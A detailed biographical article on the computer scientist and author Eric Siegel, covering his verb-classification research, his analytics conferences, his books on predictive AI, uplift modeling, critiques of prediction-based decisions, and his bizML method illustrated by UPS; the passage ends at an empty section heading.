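# Eric Siegel: career, books and public views on AI

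## Research and teaching at Columbia, and the first companies

Eric Siegel is an American computer scientist, consultant and author. He taught at Columbia University from 1997 to 2001 and founded the Predictive Analytics World conferences in 2009. He wrote *Predictive Analytics* (2013) and *The AI Playbook* (2024), and is chief executive of the software company Gooder AI.

Nearly all of this work concerns machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. For example, a bank that wants to stop fraudulent card payments has records of past payments and knows whether each one was fraudulent. That known answer is the payment's label. A learning program searches the labelled payments for a pattern that separates fraud from the rest. This search is called training, and the resulting pattern is the model, which gives the probability that a new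 payment is fraudulent. The bank tests the model on labelled payments that it kept out of the training, because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

The bank saves money only when the probability changes what happens to a payment. Someone has to set up the bank's systems to block risky payments or pass them to an employee. This step, using a model's output to change what an organisation does, is called deployment.

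Predictive AI, also known by the older term predictive analytics, gives each case a probability that a business can act on. Generative AI produces text, images or code. Its best-known form is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and carry out instructions. Both kinds are based on machine learning. Siegel's doctoral research dealt with language, but it was predictive because his models sorted verbs into classes and did not generate text.

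### Degrees, rank and teaching

According to his 2022 curriculum vitae, Siegel earned a BA in computer science from Brandeis University in 1991, then a master's degree (1992) and a doctorate (1997) from Columbia. But his publication list on Columbia's website dates the dissertation to 1998, and names the computer scientist Kathleen McKeown as its adviser.

Siegel was an assistant professor of computer science at Columbia from 1997 to 2001, according to his page on the university's site. His biographies usually call him a "former Columbia University professor", which is accurate but could suggest a more senior post. Assistant professor is the first full-time faculty rank at American universities, below associate and full professor. He may have stopped teaching before the appointment ended, since the last Columbia course on his CV is from spring 2000. Two decades later, he held a one-year visiting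 post at the University of Virginia's business school.

Siegel taught five graduate classes in those years: machine learning three times, artificial intelligence once, and "advanced intelligent systems", which combined machine learning with expert systems, once. He also taught nine sections of introductory courses, six of them for students from outside computer science. By his account, he was one of three winners of the engineering school's Distinguished Faculty Teaching Award in 1999. The school's alumni association set up the award in 1996, and Columbia Engineering's *Faculty & Student Awards* says it recognises excellent teaching and dedication to undergraduates. In the award's first year, any engineering undergraduate could nominate a teacher by e-mail, and a committee of two alumni and three students chose the winners from end-of-term student critiques, according to Columbia University's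 *New Distinguished Faculty Teaching Award*. Siegel's current biography mentions the award alongside his graduate courses in machine learning and AI, but its focus on undergraduates makes it more likely that he won it for his introductory classes. His CV also lists a departmental award in 1997 for his teaching as a doctoral student, and says he was one of 19 finalists, out of more than 350 nominees, for a university-wide teaching prize in 2000.

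He also sang to his students. In icrunchdata's interview *Eric Siegel of Predictive Analytics World Talks Analytics and Sings Data Mining*, he listed a rap about pointers, another about machine learning and a rhapsody on knowledge representation, and said he got the idea from hearing about a mathematics teacher who did the same. In *Debugging Angst*, Siegel fitted the lyrics of one song to the C programming language for his introductory class. They cover common beginners' mistakes, such as a missing semicolon or a single equals sign where C needs two. In *Why do fools fall into infinite loops*, Siegel (1999) described three songs, each meant to help students past one of the hardest points of a first programming course, and reported "empirical and anecdotal results" that the songs helped them learn.

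### Telling states from events

Siegel's doctoral research addressed a narrow problem in getting computers to understand text, which was how to distinguish clauses that describe an event ("You called your father") from those that describe a state ("You resemble your father"). A program has to make this distinction before it can work out the order in which things happened. For example, if Sue mentions Miami and Jim cringes, he cringes after she mentions it, but if Jim already knows, he knew before she mentioned it. The fullest account is Siegel and McKeown's *Learning Methods to Combine Linguistic Indicators*, published in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in December 2000.

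English speakers say "she was jogging" but not "she was resembling her father", so a verb that often appears in the progressive probably describes an event. A program can learn little from a single clause, because an event verb can appear without any such marker. Siegel therefore measured how often each verb occurs with each of 13 markers across a large body of text. The markers included the progressive, the perfect tense, words like "then", and "not" or "never". The verb's overall frequency was a fourteenth measure. He called these numbers linguistic indicators.

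The text came from 3,224 hospital discharge summaries, about 1.16 million words, from which an automatic parser extracted 97,973 clauses. Some indicators worked for reasons specific to hospitals. "Not" or "never" accompanied state verbs 4.44% of the time but event verbs only 1.56%, according to the paper because doctors record diagnoses they have ruled out but seldom procedures they did not perform.

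The researchers labeled 1,851 clauses by hand, testing whether each one read naturally after "What happened was". They discarded 373 that had been parsed incorrectly and split the remaining 1,478 evenly into training and test sets. They left out clauses whose main verb was "be" or "have", nearly a third of the corpus, because "be" always marks a state and "have" is so ambiguous that Siegel treated it separately. The results below therefore apply to the other two thirds.

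The procedure is easiest to follow on one sentence, "She felt sick for two weeks". It comes from an earlier report on the same experiment, by Siegel, in *Learning Methods for Combining Linguistic Indicators to Classify Verbs*, a conference paper of 1997. A program that summarises how long things last has to see that the two weeks measure the feeling itself. In "She left the room for a minute", by contrast, the minute measures the absence that followed the leaving. The program picks out the main verb, "feel", and looks up its indicators: 1,177 occurrences, with "not" or "never" in 4.61% of them. It takes these numbers through a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that the learning program has built from the training clauses:

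1. Does the verb occur fewer than 2,013 times? It does, at 1,177.
2. Does it come with "not" or "never" at least 3.48% of the time? Yes, at 4.61%.
3. Does it occur at least 314 times? Yes again, and this branch ends in the label "state".

The answer is right. In the training half, three verbs ("feel", "appear" and "require") received that label, and all 19 clauses containing them described states.

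The program did not use the words "sick" or "two weeks". It classified the verb and applied the result to every clause the verb headed, so it could not distinguish "His lumbar puncture showed evidence of white cells" (a state) from "He showed me the photographs" (an event). This caused few errors in hospital prose, where most verbs are used in one sense. Siegel and McKeown calculated that the method could classify at most 97.4% of the test clauses correctly.

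They compared the decision tree with two other ways of combining the 14 numbers. Logistic regression gives each indicator a weight, adds up the weighted values and turns the sum into a probability. Genetic programming starts with a pool of random formulas, keeps the ones that classify the training clauses best, and recombines and mutates them. They ran it until it had tried 50,000 new formulas. Siegel had published on genetic programming since 1994, and he and the computer scientist John Koza had co-edited the papers of a 1995 symposium on it.

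The baseline classified every clause as an event, which was correct for 619 of the 739 test clauses (83.8%) but identified none of the states.

| Method | Accuracy on test clauses | Share of states found |
|---|---|---|
| Call every verb an event | 83.8% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 86.7% | 34.2% |
| Genetic programming (average of seven runs) | 91.2% | 47.4% |
| Decision tree | 93.9% | 74.2% |
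| Memorise each verb's usual class | 94.5% | 69.2% |

The decision tree clearly beat the baseline. Part of the gain could be achieved with frequency alone, which reached 88.0% by classifying one very common verb, "show", as a state and every other verb as an event. That was better than logistic regression with all 14 indicators. The tree still reached 92.4% without the frequency indicator.

The last row shows the results for a program that ignored the indicators. It classified each verb by how the hand-marked clauses used it, and guessed "event" for any verb it had not seen. It was right slightly more often than the best learned model, by about four clauses out of 739. The tree found more of the states, roughly 89 of the 120 against 83, but mislabelled more events. That could be a good tradeoff for a system that searches medical records for diagnoses, which are mostly states.

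The main argument for the indicators is that they work on verbs nobody has labelled. The paper tested this only on a second task, distinguishing events that reach an end point ("I made a fire") from events that do not ("I gazed at the sunset") in ten novels. Always guessing "end point" scored 63.3%. Logistic regression scored 70.5%, and 67.2% when the researchers removed every test verb from its training data. The lower score beats always guessing by a small margin, about twelve clauses out of 308. Memorising scored 70.8% on the novels, below the 74.0% for CART, another method of growing decision trees. People also found the task hard. In a pilot on 89 clauses from the novels, two linguists agreed on whether 81 described a state or an event. Both judged 57 clauses to be events, and they agreed on whether 46 of those reached an end point.

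Later researchers treated Siegel's work as a starting point, which gives it a modest but secure place in the literature. *Aspectuality Across Genre* (2020) calls it the first general-purpose study of the problem, but notes that it built on work by Judith Klavans and Martin Chodorow, who in 1992 ranked verbs by how often they occur with such markers.

### Kargo, CounterStorm and Prediction Impact

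Siegel's time at his first company overlapped with his Columbia post. According to his CV, he was cofounder and chief technology officer of Kargo, a New York wireless software firm, from 1999 to 2001, and led a team of 20 engineers. He also reports leading a $250,000 fundraising round and helping to raise another $2.75 million.

Kargo's main technical product was Morphis, which adapted web pages for early mobile phones that read different markup languages. As Cover Pages' *Wireless Abstract XML (WAX) Used in Morphis Wireless Content Transcoder* (2001) explained, a developer wrote a page once in an abstract language. Morphis then looked up the requesting device in a registry, translated the page into a language that device could display, and chose a suitable version of each image. The software did not use machine learning, and Kargo gave it away as open source.

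The product is well documented, but the accounts of Siegel's cofounding, team and fundraising all rest on his word. The project's own credits, in Morphis' *About Us*, name sixteen people but not Siegel. This does not contradict his CV, since a chief technology officer need not appear on a list of contributors. After the dot-com crash of 2001, Kargo stopped selling software to wireless operators and moved into mobile advertising, according to AdExchanger's *Mobile Ad Firm Kargo Eyes Programmatic Premium*. By then Siegel's time there was over or nearly over.

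CounterStorm was much closer to his research. The CV lists him as cofounder and director of technology integration from 2001 to 2003. The company sold software that watched computer networks for attacks. Most such products at the time looked for the signatures of known attacks, so they could not detect new ones. CounterStorm's software learned what normal traffic on a network looked like and alerted administrators to anything outside it, according to Route Fifty's *New weapon revealed for defense against zero-day attacks* (2009). This too is learning from examples, but from ordinary traffic, so nobody has to supply labelled attacks.

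Sources other than Siegel support the company's connection to Columbia. Route Fifty traces its technology to the university and to research money from the Defense and Homeland Security departments. The CV of Columbia computer scientist Salvatore Stolfo lists him as chief science adviser to the firm, originally called System Detection Inc., from 2001 to 2006. Stolfo had sat on Siegel's dissertation committee, and in April 2003 the two published a paper with two colleagues on detecting surveillance of high-bandwidth networks. Siegel is again the only source for what he did inside the company. He says he moved methods from Columbia's laboratories into the product, led work on a system for a government agency he does not name, wrote grant proposals, and introduced the lead investor.

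In 2003 he set up on his own as president of Prediction Impact, a consultancy that offered machine learning services and training and sold analytics software. Siegel says its clients ranged from Fortune 100 companies to small research groups, but he names none of them in his CV, offering a list on request, so the scale of the consulting is hard to judge. The firm ran public and in-house courses on predictive analytics for business and marketing from 2003 to 2013. In November 2003 Siegel also taught a two-day course for the software company Salford Systems on CART, the decision-tree method that had done best on the novels. He was now teaching company staff, and from 2009 he reached many more of them through his conferences.

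## "Predictive Analytics": the book, the conferences and the courses

### The conferences

Siegel launched the trade conference Predictive Analytics World in San Francisco in February 2009. Employees of banks, retailers and other companies speak there about how they use predictive models. By 2013 the conference ran seven times a year in North America and Europe, he said in *Analytics Power Player* (2013), an interview with Analytics magazine. Many rival "big data" events had started by then, and he thought his conference's strict focus on prediction set it apart.

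Siegel was founding chair of Text Analytics World, a conference on software that analyses documents, from 2011 to 2016. He also added separate events to the series for government, healthcare, finance, manufacturing and personnel management. In 2018 he founded Deep Learning World, on neural networks with many layers. The same year the organisers began holding several of the industry conferences in one place, because vendors and attendees wanted to meet everybody there, according to Machine Learning Week's *HYBRID AI 2026*. The combined event became Machine Learning Week, and an online climate conference joined it in 2021.

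Generative AI then got a sister conference, Generative AI World, and a growing share of the main conference, Machine Learning Week. At the June 2025 event in Phoenix, two of the six tracks covered only generative AI and a third covered combining it with predictive AI, according to Machine Learning Week's *Agenda*. The 2026 event, scheduled for May 5–6 in San Francisco, was renamed HYBRID AI 2026, with that combination as its theme.

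The conference attendance figures come from Siegel himself. He gave a total of over 10,000 since 2009 in the preface to his book's 2016 edition. A later biography in Predictive Analytics World's *About the Dr. Data Show* gives more than 17,000, including Deep Learning World. These totals may count repeat attendees more than once. At several events a year, they suggest a few hundred people at each.

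The organisers bar analytics software vendors from speaking in the core programme, though they can become sponsors. They also favour proposals that report measured results, especially against a control group, according to Machine Learning Week's *Speak at ML Week's HYBRID AI 2026*. Siegel's Gooder AI sells software, but the 2026 programme listed him for a keynote as the conference's founder.

### The newsletter, the show and the courses

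*The Machine Learning Times* started in 2009 as *The Predictive Analytics Times*. Siegel is executive editor of the site, which carries industry news, technical articles and reprints of his *Forbes* columns.

*The Dr. Data Show* began as ten short web videos, released between September 2018 and January 2020, in which Siegel explained machine learning to a general audience. One covers why correlation is not causation, another covers why computers predict deaths, and the last advertises Machine Learning Week. He revived the show in 2022 as a podcast for data scientists and business leaders. Many episodes are readings of his *Forbes* articles. Luba Gloukhova became the podcast's first co-host in 2026, according to the episode list in Siegel's *The Dr. Data Show with Eric Siegel and Luba Gloukhova*.

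From 2008 to 2020, Siegel sold *Predictive Analytics Applied*, a self-paced online course that condensed the in-person training he gave through Prediction Impact. According to Siegel's CV, its first half was used for several years in a certificate programme at the University of California, Irvine. In 2020 he started *Machine Learning Rock Star*, a three-course series on Coursera, with the software company SAS. It teaches business people how to launch a machine learning project from start to finish, and he also recommends it to technical staff. SAS hosts his other current course, *Machine Learning Leadership and Practice*, which has more than 140 videos. It covers modelling methods and project management, with software demonstrations, so it suits both project leaders and people who build models.

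### The first book

Wiley published *Predictive Analytics: The Power to Predict Who Will Click, Buy, Lie, or Die* in February 2013. Siegel described it to Analytics magazine as "an intro textbook disguised as a fun, entertaining, pop science book". The book contains no mathematics. Its seven chapters run from deployment and ethics through data and decision trees to more advanced subjects, such as IBM's *Jeopardy!*-playing computer Watson.

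In an extract on the Predictive Analytics World site, Siegel gives the book's thesis as "a little prediction goes a long way" and calls this the Prediction Effect. To be useful, predictions only have to be better than guessing. In an invented example, a firm can mail a million people at $1 each and makes $40 on every buyer. If 2% buy, the firm takes in $800,000 and loses $200,000 overall. A model then picks out a quarter of the list who are twice as likely to buy as the average person. Mailing only those 250,000 people brings 10,000 buyers and a profit of $150,000, even though 96% of the people selected buy nothing.

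Hewlett-Packard is one of the book's main cases. Siegel gave the details in a 2013 article for the professional society INFORMS, also titled *Predictive Analytics*. Two HP analysts in Bangalore gathered two years of records on employees' salaries, raises, job ratings and job rotations, and on whether each person had quit. The resulting model gave each of the company's roughly 330,000 workers a "Flight Risk" score. The 40% of employees with the highest scores included 75% of those who would quit, whereas a random 40% would have included 40% of them.

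Turnover in a team of about 300 that handled salespeople's pay then fell from 20% in some regions to 15%. HP gave the scores part of the credit, but Siegel mentions no comparable team that worked without them, so something else may have caused the drop. HP also estimated that the system could save $300 million across the company. Joel Schectman of the *Wall Street Journal* described the system as a 2011 pilot.

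The other prominent case was Chase Bank, which used decision trees in the late 1990s to predict which customers would pay off their mortgages early, often by refinancing with a competitor. Chase found that customers paying more than 7.94% interest were much more likely to refinance elsewhere, according to CUInsight's *Predictive analytics expert tells 2016 TMG Executive Summit attendees* (2016). The bank could use the predictions to try to keep those customers or decide which mortgages to sell to other banks. Before the book came out, Siegel wrote in Predictive Analytics World's *Predictive Analytics for Banking and Credit* that the bank had seen "a $600 million windfall in one year".

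He later retracted that figure on the Predictive Analytics World blog. His source had since told him he doubted it, and a second person from the project questioned how much, if at all, Chase had used the predictions to sell mortgages, but confirmed that the bank had used them to retain customers. Siegel apologised for not having looked for a second source and said nobody had compelled him to make the correction. The retraction leaves neither case with a confirmed dollar gain.

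The 2016 edition expanded the book's table of short cases from 147 to 182. According to Siegel's new preface, *The “Predictive Analytics” FAQ*, the edition also added a discussion of why the US National Security Agency would want predictive models to find suspects, and a section on how analysts can mistake random noise in large data sets for discoveries. He wrote that more than 30 colleges and universities had used the book as a textbook by then, and the number is now in the hundreds, according to his current biographies.

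### Uplift modeling

The mailing example above counted everyone who bought as a success, but as the last chapter explains, some of them would have bought without the mailing.

In another invented example, a firm mails 1,000 people at $1 each, and 6% of them buy, at a profit of $40 per sale. If 5% would have bought anyway, the mailing caused only 10 of the 60 sales. Those 10 were worth $400, so the mailing lost $600. Crediting it with all 60 sales, worth $2,400, would wrongly show a gain of $1,400.

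Uplift modeling predicts how much an action, such as mailing an offer, changes a person's behaviour. Nobody can observe that change directly, because each person either gets the offer or does not. A firm therefore has to run an experiment, mailing the offer to a random part of its list and leaving the rest alone. The learning program then analyses both groups together to find the kinds of people whose buying differs most between the two groups.

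Suppose the 1,000 people are 800 regular customers and 200 newcomers. The regulars make 50 purchases whether or not they get a letter. The newcomers make 10 purchases if they get a letter and none otherwise. An ordinary model that predicts who will buy after a mailing ranks the regulars higher, because their purchase rate is 6.25%, against 5% for the newcomers. An uplift model ranks the newcomers higher. Mailing only the newcomers costs $200 and brings in $400, for a real profit of $200.

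Marketers call people like the newcomers "persuadables" and people like the regulars "sure things". They call people whom contact drives away "sleeping dogs". The Norwegian telecom company Telenor found that some of its campaigns to keep customers were prompting others to leave. *Predicting "Do Not Disturbs"* retells this story from the book. After Telenor adopted uplift modeling, its return on the campaigns rose elevenfold, according to SAS's *How do you know if you are targeting the "right" customers?* (2012). SAS also describes a bank that raised its return fivefold and cut costs by 40%.

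These results come from a company that sells analytics software, and a return that starts near zero can multiply many times. The logic of the method does not depend on the results, however. Siegel made the case for the method in a 2011 white paper sponsored by Pitney Bowes Business Insight, and his book was the first to report that Barack Obama's 2012 campaign had used it to choose which voters to contact. An article in the Machine Learning Times lists nine organisations with publicly presented successes, including Fidelity, Staples and US Bank.

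### The "accuracy fallacy"

In a November 2019 opinion piece for *Scientific American*, *The Media’s Coverage of AI is Bogus*, Siegel accused researchers and journalists of presenting weak predictions as strong ones. He mainly criticized a 2018 Stanford study whose summary reported 91% accuracy in distinguishing gay from straight men by their faces. *Newsweek* took this to mean that AI could tell from a picture whether a man was gay.

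The 91% is how often the model could pick out the gay man when given one gay man and one straight man. This score equals a standard measure called AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of real cases a model finds against its false alarm rate. Siegel accepts AUC as a legitimate measure but objects to calling it accuracy, which in machine learning means the share of all cases that a model gets right.

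Nobody supplies such pairs outside the laboratory, and the study used a figure of about 7% for the share of men who are gay, or 70 in 1,000. Siegel says that a user could set the model to find two thirds of them, about 47, but more than half of the men it flagged would then be straight. That could happen even if the model wrongly flagged only one in twenty of the 930 straight men. In a longer version, KDnuggets' *Accuracy Fallacy* (2019), he adds that calling every man straight would be 93% accurate but would find no gay men.

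Siegel loosely describes the errors as "a high false positive rate". The term normally means the share of straight men wrongly flagged, which could be little more than 5% here. His point about the share of flags that are wrong still holds.

In the longer version he applies the argument to a study from Emory and Harvard universities that reported 90% accuracy in predicting psychosis from patients' speech. The researchers tested their main result on 10 patients and gave the accuracy for a group in which half would develop psychosis. The share of false alarms depends heavily on the true proportion. Suppose a model is right about 90% of people who will develop psychosis and 90% of those who will not. If 23% of a group of 1,000 will develop it, as in the study's training sample, the model correctly flags 207 people and wrongly flags 77. If 3% will, the rate Siegel gives for the general population,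 it correctly flags 27 and wrongly flags 97, so nearly four in five of the people flagged are false alarms.

The arithmetic is sound and useful to anyone who reads such headlines. Siegel also says the evidence suggests that researchers set out to mislead the press, which is much harder to show. He points to misleading summaries, but these could also come from carelessness or from habit in a field that routinely uses AUC.

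### Privacy and fairness

Siegel's main privacy concern is that a model can create sensitive information that a person never gave anyone. HP inferred which employees meant to resign, and the retailer Target inferred which customers were pregnant. In his view, the intrusion happens when someone applies a pattern to an individual, not during the learning itself, which looks for patterns across many records.

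Siegel compares predictive analytics to a knife, which can do good or harm, and thinks banning it would be like forbidding deduction. In the INFORMS article, he lists benefits such as better healthcare, fraud detection and less junk mail. He told Analytics magazine that the first and most important step was to let the public see what was going on, and that organisations needed to monitor carefully how they act on sensitive predictions.

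In criminal justice, Siegel worries most about wrong predictions. Judges and parole boards use risk scores to decide who stays in prison, so a wrong prediction can now cause an injustice, and no one can check whether a prisoner would have offended if released. According to a summary of another of his Scientific American opinion pieces, *How to Fight Bias with Predictive Policing*, predictive policing can perpetuate inequality but "if done right" can advance social justice. He also sided with the intelligence agencies on bulk data collection in a 2015 *Newsweek* article, *Halting NSA Bulk Data Collection Compromises Intelligence*, listed in Predictive Analytics World's *Predictive Analytics in the Press*.

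### The case against predicting people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less willing to accept such uses. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), which they wrote with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas, examines systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures. It identifies 47 examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studies eight closely. One is COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date. Others help decide whom to hire and which families to investigate for mistreating children.

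"Against Predictive Optimization" lists seven flaws that better engineering cannot easily fix. One is that a correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. A court that sets high bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. Another is that developers often predict a poor substitute for what they care about. The company Optum used patients' healthcare costs to estimate their medical needs, but people with little access to care can be very ill and still have low costs.

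Models also perform worse in settings that differ from their training data. Some American courts used a risk tool in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, and so detained too many people. Epic, a healthcare software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, but a later study found 0.63, meaning the tool ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't 63% of the time.

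The remaining flaws are unequal performance between groups, people changing their behaviour to suit the system, and the lack of any way to appeal. A Dutch algorithm led to 30,000 parents being wrongly accused of welfare fraud, many on the basis of incorrect data they could not contest. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should treat every such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws.

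Narayanan and Kapoor brought the argument to general readers in their book *AI Snake Oil*. One of their main examples is a competition in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four. Jason Collins (2026), in his review *Narayanan and Kapoor’s AI Snake Oil*, replied that this level of accuracy is still worth having. He calculated that a school looking for the 10% of pupils who most need help would find close to 30% of them with the better models, compared with 10% by picking at random.

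Collins makes the same objection about COMPAS, which ranks the future offender as the higher risk in 64% of pairs. Narayanan and Kapoor call this only slightly better than a coin flip, but Collins points out that it is nearly two times in three. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that a rule based on age and prior offences does as well, which weakens the case for a secret formula with 137 questions. Collins agrees and wishes they had recommended the simple rule.

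Siegel's thesis leads to the same reply as Collins's, although most of his writing on the subject predates the paper. He concedes the point about accuracy, having written that many human behaviours "defy reliable prediction", but says that organisations profit anyway. This argument works well for mailings, where the firm pays $1 for each mistake and collects the gains. It works much less well for bail or child welfare, where the organisation still gets the average benefit but a defendant or a family suffers the far greater harm from each mistake.

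Siegel's best answer is uplift modeling, which addresses the first flaw by predicting what an action will change. A university could use it to predict which students a tutor would help. But it requires an experiment, and a court cannot jail defendants at random to run one. It also doesn't help people dispute a prediction. Most of HP's employees did not know that the company was scoring them, so a worker with a wrong Flight Risk score had no practical way to challenge it.

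## The AI Playbook and the problem of unused models

In his second book, *The AI Playbook* (MIT Press, February 2024), Siegel argues that companies often pay for a good model and then fail to use it. HP and the American courts, by contrast, acted on their models' predictions.

He gives a small example of the problem in the Machine Learning Times article *To Deploy Machine Learning, You Must Manage Operational Change*. A University of Virginia student found that a rural county could collect its rubbish with half as many trucks a day. The county's officials had volunteered their time and data, but replied that they could never change the routes because the drivers had built their days around them. One driver visited their mother on the way home, and another stopped at a favourite bakery.

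### How many models go unused

Siegel's main evidence is a 2023 survey of 328 data professionals in 49 countries, described in Rexer Analytics' *Data Science Survey*. Only 22% said their "revolutionary" models, meaning those that would give the organisation a new process or capability, are usually deployed. Siegel reported in *Survey: Machine Learning Projects Still Routinely Fail to Deploy* that another 43% said at least 80% of these models fail to deploy.

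The 22% figure excludes updates to models already in use and models that improve an existing process. Across all kinds of project, 32% said their models usually reach deployment. Both figures are shares of respondents, so they don't mean that 78% or 68% of models go unused. A low deployment rate also doesn't reflect only waste, since a company is right to drop a model that turns out not to be worth using.

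Siegel had a stake in the survey, because his conference organisation helped Rexer design, promote and analyse it, and he pushed for the questions about deployment. He also ran an earlier poll with the website KDnuggets, in which most data scientists said that no more than 20% of the models they had meant to deploy were deployed, according to KDnuggets' *Models Are Rarely Deployed*. Enterprise Strategy Group's *Decoding the Data Universe* (2024), a separate survey, found a somewhat milder problem, with 45% of organisations saying they put a quarter or fewer of their models into use.

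It is hard to tell whether the problem is getting worse. In Rexer's 2015 survey of 1,220 respondents, just under two thirds said that their models were deployed most or all of the time, about twice the share in 2023. But differences in who answered or how Rexer worded the question could explain much of the fall. The latest survey on Rexer's list is from 2023. In articles from 2025 and 2026, Siegel still says that most predictive projects fail to launch, but he gives no newer figures.

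In MIT Sloan's article *The AI Playbook: 6 steps for launching predictive AI projects*, Stackpole also cites a study by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, which found that only 10% of companies got a significant financial benefit from AI. This is weaker evidence for Siegel's argument, because a company can use its models and still earn little from them.

Siegel thinks the main cause is the way companies run these projects, though he also blames hype about AI. Data scientists enjoy building models and assume they will be used, while managers leave the details to the data scientists. When the model is ready, a manager has to decide whether to change an operation that the company depends on. Often the manager doesn't understand the model well enough to take the risk, and the model is never deployed. The 2023 survey gives this explanation some support. Only 49% of respondents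 said the managers who approve deployment usually know enough to decide well, and only 48% said their organisation measures the performance of its projects most or all of the time.

### The six steps

Siegel's remedy is a procedure he calls bizML. He developed it at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, where he spent 2022–2023 as the first Bodily Bicentennial Professor in Analytics. *Probabilistic Doing* (Mitchell, 2023) describes his final lecture there, in which he presented the procedure. He later said he had spent hours devising a five-letter name that might catch on with business people.

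His main example is the delivery company UPS. Each morning, staff at a typical UPS centre load 55 trucks with about 300 packages each. They have to start planning the loads the day before. At the time of the project, the system was still missing the addresses of up to 30% of the packages when planning began. A late package can add miles to a truck's route, and by then there may be no time to rearrange the loads.

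Siegel's *Getting Machine Learning Projects from Idea to Execution* sets out the steps and applies each one to UPS. Stackpole describes how managers and data scientists share the work.

1. Set the deployment goal, which states what the model will predict and what the company will do about it. Managers who know the operation's problems have to take part, because data scientists can't judge alone what would be useful. UPS wanted to predict which addresses would receive a package, so that it could plan the trucks' loads earlier.
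2. Define the prediction exactly. Managers supply the business conditions, and data scientists turn them into something a model can learn. UPS needed to know how many packages and stops each destination would require the next day. For example, three office buildings at one address might need two stops, with three packages at each, by 8:30 a.m.
3. Choose the measures of success, and how well the model must do on them before the company will use it. Managers and data scientists agree on these together. The UPS measures included miles driven, fuel used and stops per mile.
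4. Prepare the data. This is more technical, but data scientists still need to know what the records mean in practice. UPS needed examples of addresses that had received deliveries on particular days and addresses that had not.
5. Train the model. Data scientists lead this step, and managers can still comment on the results.
6. Deploy the model. The manager in charge of the operation authorises the change, and the staff carry it out. At UPS, this meant planning the trucks' loads from a list of both known and predicted packages.

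The order of the steps is slightly misleading, because a team has to plan most of step 6 during step 1. Siegel also fitted the UPS project to the steps afterwards. UPS began introducing its new planning software in 2003, almost twenty years before he developed bizML, so the case illustrates the method without testing it.

### What happened at UPS

The software, Package Flow Technology (PFT), used a model to estimate the chance of a delivery the next day at each of 200 million American addresses. It added the most likely deliveries, such as those with a chance above 80%, to the list of known ones. It then updated the plan about every two minutes as packages arrived, and by morning it had dropped any predicted deliveries whose packages had not appeared.

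In 2005, Computerworld reported early problems at about a third of the roughly 300 centres that had the software. Experienced loaders would recognise an address and put the package on the truck where they thought it belonged, often without updating the system. A driver would then try to deliver a package that was on another driver's truck.

Jack Levis, the UPS manager who led the project, responded with much more training. His team stayed at each centre until its results improved and moved some loaders to areas where they wouldn't recognise the addresses. It also rewarded managers whose staff rarely overrode the plan and whose trucks left on time. Levis later said two thirds of his effort had gone into deployment.

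In *Try this 5-point plan to successfully launch the world's most important technology*, his summary of the book, Siegel says that machine learning is "a key component" of a system that saves UPS 185 million miles and $350 million a year. UPS's figures suggest that most or all of the dollar savings come from a different part of the system.

That part is ORION, which works out the order in which each driver should make deliveries. It uses optimisation algorithms to search for cheaper routes, and sets the final route only after staff have loaded the van and every address is known. In *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017) expected ORION to save $300–400 million a year. Siegel's $350 million is the midpoint of that range. According to INFORMS's *UPS On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation (ORION) Project*, these savings are in addition to PFT's.

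The mileage figure, by contrast, covers both systems. UPS credited PFT with saving 85 million miles a year, and UPS (2016) expected ORION to save another 100 million.

Siegel gives much lower figures for prediction itself, 18.5 million miles and $35 million a year, in *Getting Machine Learning Projects from Idea to Execution*. Each is exactly a tenth of the combined total. Levis informally credited the model with 10% to 25% of PFT's gains, which would be roughly 8.5 to 21 million miles, so the mileage is plausible. The $35 million is less well supported, because it is a tenth of a sum that seems to cover ORION alone.

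All these estimates come from UPS, and there doesn't seem to be an independent audit. Holland and colleagues were UPS employees, and INFORMS both published their paper and gave ORION its Edelman Award. INFORMS also reports that ORION had saved more than $320 million by December 2015, when about 35,000 of the 55,000 drivers were using it. Building and deploying it cost over $295 million.

ORION does support Siegel's broader point. In its first field tests, the routes looked cheaper on a computer, but drivers couldn't use them because the routes changed too much from day to day and didn't account for how staff had loaded the vans. UPS had to add rules that kept the routes closer to familiar ones, correct its maps, and eventually assign 700 people full time to deployment.

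### Turning predictions into money

Since the book came out, Siegel has focused on the third step. Data scientists usually report technical measures such as AUC, from which a manager can learn little about what a model is worth. He wants them to estimate profit or savings instead, and calls this ML valuation.

In *Predictive AI Must Be Valuated* (Machine Learning Times, 2025), Siegel works through an example using data from real online purchases. A bank handles 10 million card payments a quarter, of which 3.5%, or 350,000, are fraudulent. A model ranks the payments by risk, and the bank has to decide how many of the riskiest to block.

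If the bank blocks the riskiest 1.5% of payments, it stops 143,000 fraudulent ones worth $18,225,000, or about $127 each. It also blocks 7,000 legitimate payments. If each of these costs the bank $75 because annoyed customers use their cards less, the bank loses $525,000 on them and still saves $17.7 million overall.

The bank can save more money by blocking more payments. In the table below, the frauds stopped and total errors at the two higher settings are calculated from Siegel's figures. An error is either a fraud that the bank misses or a legitimate payment that it blocks.

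| Share of payments blocked | Frauds stopped | Legitimate payments blocked | Total errors | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 143,000 | 7,000 | 214,000 | $17.7 million |
| 2.33% | 198,000 | 35,000 | 187,000 | $25 million |
| 2.94% | 222,000 | 72,000 | 200,000 | Over $26 million |

Blocking 2.33% is more accurate than blocking 2.94% but saves about $1 million less, because the two kinds of error have different costs. Blocking a $127 payment that has a 40% chance of being fraudulent prevents an average loss of about $51 (40% of $127) and costs an average of $45 (60% of $75). The bank gains by blocking it, even though the payment is probably legitimate. At these costs, blocking saves money once the chance of fraud passes 37%, whereas a bank trying only to minimize errors would wait until 50%.

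Siegel suggests that the bank might prefer blocking 2.33% to using the most profitable setting, because this halves the number of customers it wrongly inconveniences and only slightly reduces its savings. The $75 may not cover all the long-term damage to the bank's reputation.

### How far the estimates depend on assumptions

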